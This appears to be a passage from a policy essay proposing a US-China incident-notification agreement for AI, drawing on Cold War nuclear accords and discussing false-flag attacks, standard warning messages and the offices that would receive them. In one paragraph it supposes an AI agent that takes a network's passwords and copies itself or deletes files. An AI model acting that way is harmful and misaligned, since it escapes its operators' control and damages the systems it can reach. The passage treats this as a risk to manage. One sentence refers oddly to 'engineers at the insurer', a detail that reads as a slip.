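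It will not always be obvious which government should report an incident. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, the developer may know nothing about it. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports, so a notice from Beijing about a Chinese model could look like an admission of guilt. The 1971 agreement avoided a similar difficulty by referring to "a nuclear weapon" without specifying its owner. An AI agreement could likewise require a government to report what it knows about a serious incident, whoever made or ran the model. It could also state that a notice is not an admission of responsibility.

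This would also help against the AI equivalent of a provocative attack. A third country might use an American model to hack into a Chinese missile base, hoping that Beijing would blame Washington. If the developer could see that the commands came from outside the United States, quickly notifying Beijing might prevent that dangerous mistake.

### Hours, minutes and the office that answers

Many AI incidents will leave more time to respond than the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. The Australian government's delay lasted months, so a rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have been a large improvement, even if translation took an hour.

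For fast-moving incidents, the two sides would need standard messages like the coded ones of 1976. An agent that has obtained a network's passwords can copy itself or delete files in seconds, and nobody can negotiate a text at that speed. Each side could use one message to warn that an agent may be active in the other's networks, another to ask whether an intrusion comes from the other side, and a third to explain that emergency measures, such as cutting off a group of servers, are not an attack. The question about an intrusion should require a reply, as some of the 1976 messages did. The victim's engineers should still disconnect the affected machines before waiting for an answer.

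Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury does not run a round-the-clock office to receive military or technical alerts. The State Department has one, the former Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose staff already handle notices about cyber incidents. Using it would save the cost of a new office and bring in staff used to standard forms. The office would still need a direct line to the main AI developers and to someone who can understand their reports.

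China may find it harder to choose which agency should receive notices. Its foreign ministry is used to dealing with Washington but doesn't defend networks. The agencies that do are closer to the security services and may be unwilling to answer questions from Americans. Whichever agency receives a notice has to pass it on to the engineers at the insurer. In 1995, Russian officials failed to pass Norway's notice of a rocket launch on to their radar crews. An unannounced practice notice would show how long a message takes to reach the engineers.
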